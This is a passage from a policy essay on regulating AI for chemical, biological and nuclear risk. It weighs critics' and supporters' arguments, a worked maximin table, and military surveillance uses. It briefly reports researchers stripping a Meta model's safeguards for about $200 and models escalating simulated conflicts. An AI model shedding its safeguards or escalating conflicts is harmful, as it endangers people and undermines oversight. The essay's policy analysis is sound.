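Weapons-based rules meet the first condition fairly well, since making the weapon is already a crime and the remaining problem is to stop people who ignore the law. They meet the second less well, because although the harm would be severe, the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant gain in novices' success from AI. Whether they meet the third depends on the remedy, since a duty to publish is far less burdensome than a ban on release.

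Wang and colleagues also criticise SB 1047 for making developers judge a model's capacity for harm before release, without knowing how people would use it. They would have regulators trace the whole path of an attack, from the intention through the biological work to its use, and identify the barriers that existing law depends on. AI might weaken those barriers by combining several steps, making the work faster and cheaper, or finding ways to use materials that nobody controls. The last possibility poses the biggest problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because controls on materials cannot stop an attacker who no longer needs the controlled ones. The EU's code already calls for developers to trace such paths, but they must still guess about future users.

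ICLE would base rules on harms people have already observed. That works for fraud or bias, which occur often enough for regulators to learn from them, but it works badly for a pandemic, because the first observed case could be catastrophic. ICLE's second choice is to regulate only the marginal risk, as NTIA defined it.

It also favours a principle from the economics of law that assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In a weapons case that is the attacker, who only has to refrain from attacking but is the least likely to do so. The party with the next lowest cost may be a DNA supplier in one case and an AI developer in another, so the principle does not rule out duties on developers.

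ICLE's warning about open models is stronger. NIST's draft advised developers to guard their weights against theft, but a collaborative project that publishes its weights cannot do this and remain open.

### Regulating the technology on purpose

Some supporters accept the critics' description and think such rules are a good idea. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, starting in development, as well as its particular uses. They write that some dangers come from the technology itself, and that one process for many dangers would be more efficient than a separate law for each. They also argue that nobody can police everything people do with a general system after its release, and that a general review might catch dangers no legislator had foreseen.

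The argument about releasing models applies best to weapons. The three law professors begin with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the safeguards from a Meta model for about $200. A released model is easy to copy and leaves little trace when it runs on someone's own computer. The professors concede that getting the recipe is not the hardest part of a biological attack.

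The efficiency argument is more troubling. If one approval process covers discrimination, job losses and weapons, the fear of weapons can justify duties unrelated to them. Arbel and colleagues welcome this effect, writing that concern about catastrophe can bring "attention, political momentum, and fundraising resources" to AI regulation and can win over people who would not otherwise care about privacy or bias. The critics suspect supporters of using this strategy.

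Arbel and colleagues also argue that deep uncertainty can justify precaution. One precautionary method, maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Score if AI adds little danger | Score if AI adds great danger | Best policy if the chance of great danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −1,000 | Below 1% |
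| Duty to publish | 99 | −900 | 1% to 4.5% |
| Licence | 80 | −500 | 4.5% to 14% |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | Above 14% |

Maximin compares policies only by their worst outcomes, so it selects the ban however small the chance of danger. Arbel and colleagues do not want to ban AI research, so they need another principle to decide how far regulation should go. They could reply that a ban also has a terrible worst outcome, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have helped cure.

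The last column comes from weighing each score by its probability. If p is the chance of great danger, the duty to publish beats having no rule when

99(1 − p) − 900p > 100(1 − p) − 1,000p

which is true when p is more than 1 in 101. A licence needs a chance more than four times as high, because it costs more if the danger turns out to be small. Different scores would move the cut-offs, but in general a costlier power needs better evidence. That favours disclosure now and leaves licensing dependent on what later trials find.

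Punishment is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. Curl and Rozenshtein note that ordinary enforcement works only if the authorities can identify and reach the culprit, and that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Punishment may not deter anonymous attackers or foreign governments. Suing the developer has limits too, since a company worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion outbreak.

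Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive rules require predictions and risk being too broad, and that intervening early in the supply chain is less precise than intervening close to the harm. Where possible, they would strengthen defences rather than restrict abilities, but they make an exception for nuclear weapons because they see no adequate defence against them.

The argument from irreversibility applies most strongly to open weights, because developers cannot recall them once published. Developers therefore have a reason to test more carefully before publishing weights than before selling access. The state laws nevertheless impose much the same duties on developers in both cases.

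LawAI, the institute that published Curl and Rozenshtein's primer, made a broader argument for oversight in 2026. It sees a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It argues that such a powerful dual-use technology will "inevitably require some degree of government oversight", so governments should keep their options open. This argument does not depend on CBRN weapons, so people who accept it have a reason to support general AI rules openly and do not need to present them as weapons rules.

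### What a focus on weapons leaves out

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the opposite criticism. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They argue that a fixation on "hypothetical" CBRN weapons has narrowed policy to compute thresholds and limits on releasing weights, while governments have neglected military uses of AI that already put civilians' lives at risk, namely intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

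Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. These relied on personal data and, they write, contributed to a large civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, but they see a precedent. Companies were already offering foundation models to the US military for work such as writing targeting reports, and off-the-shelf models often escalated simulated conflicts.

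Khlaaf and colleagues are especially concerned about personal data. Commercial models learn from enormous amounts of it, and an adversary can sometimes extract parts of the training data by querying a model, even if the weights are secure. The researchers recommend that policymakers address the personal data in training sets, require military systems to have traceable components and data, and consider separating military models from commercial ones.

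They are right that none of the rules in the table restricts surveillance or targeting by the government that wrote it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even the military-intelligence provision that Commerce used against Anthropic concerns foreign services.

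It is harder to show that attention to CBRN weapons caused the neglect. Governments have an obvious reason to exempt their own armed forces, and might have done so even if nobody had mentioned bioweapons. Policymakers also gave personal data some attention. A 2024 executive order by President Biden restricted bulk transfers of it to hostile countries although, as Khlaaf and colleagues point out, it did not cover models trained on such data.

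Arbel and colleagues predict the opposite effect, that concern about one AI danger makes people more willing to act on others. The federal bills of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. Their sponsors moved from weapons to cyberattacks and loss of control, but the main proposals did not add government surveillance to the dangers they covered.

The word "hypothetical" also fits less well now than it did in 2024. Since then, Anthropic has disclosed five cases of worrying biological research, though none is known to involve a weapon. The military examples involve real deaths, but from a different kind of AI. In 2024, both sides based their arguments about foundation models largely on what might happen.

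Surveillance became a public controversy in 2026 anyway, through Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that existing law offers limited protection because the government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone but can often acquire data about people in other ways. Khlaaf and colleagues had raised the same concern about data that agencies buy from brokers.

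LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk settings. This rule would need no compute threshold, because it would apply to a particular government use whatever the size of the model. Regulating uses, as the critics prefer, works well here because Congress knows who the user is and can refuse permission in advance.
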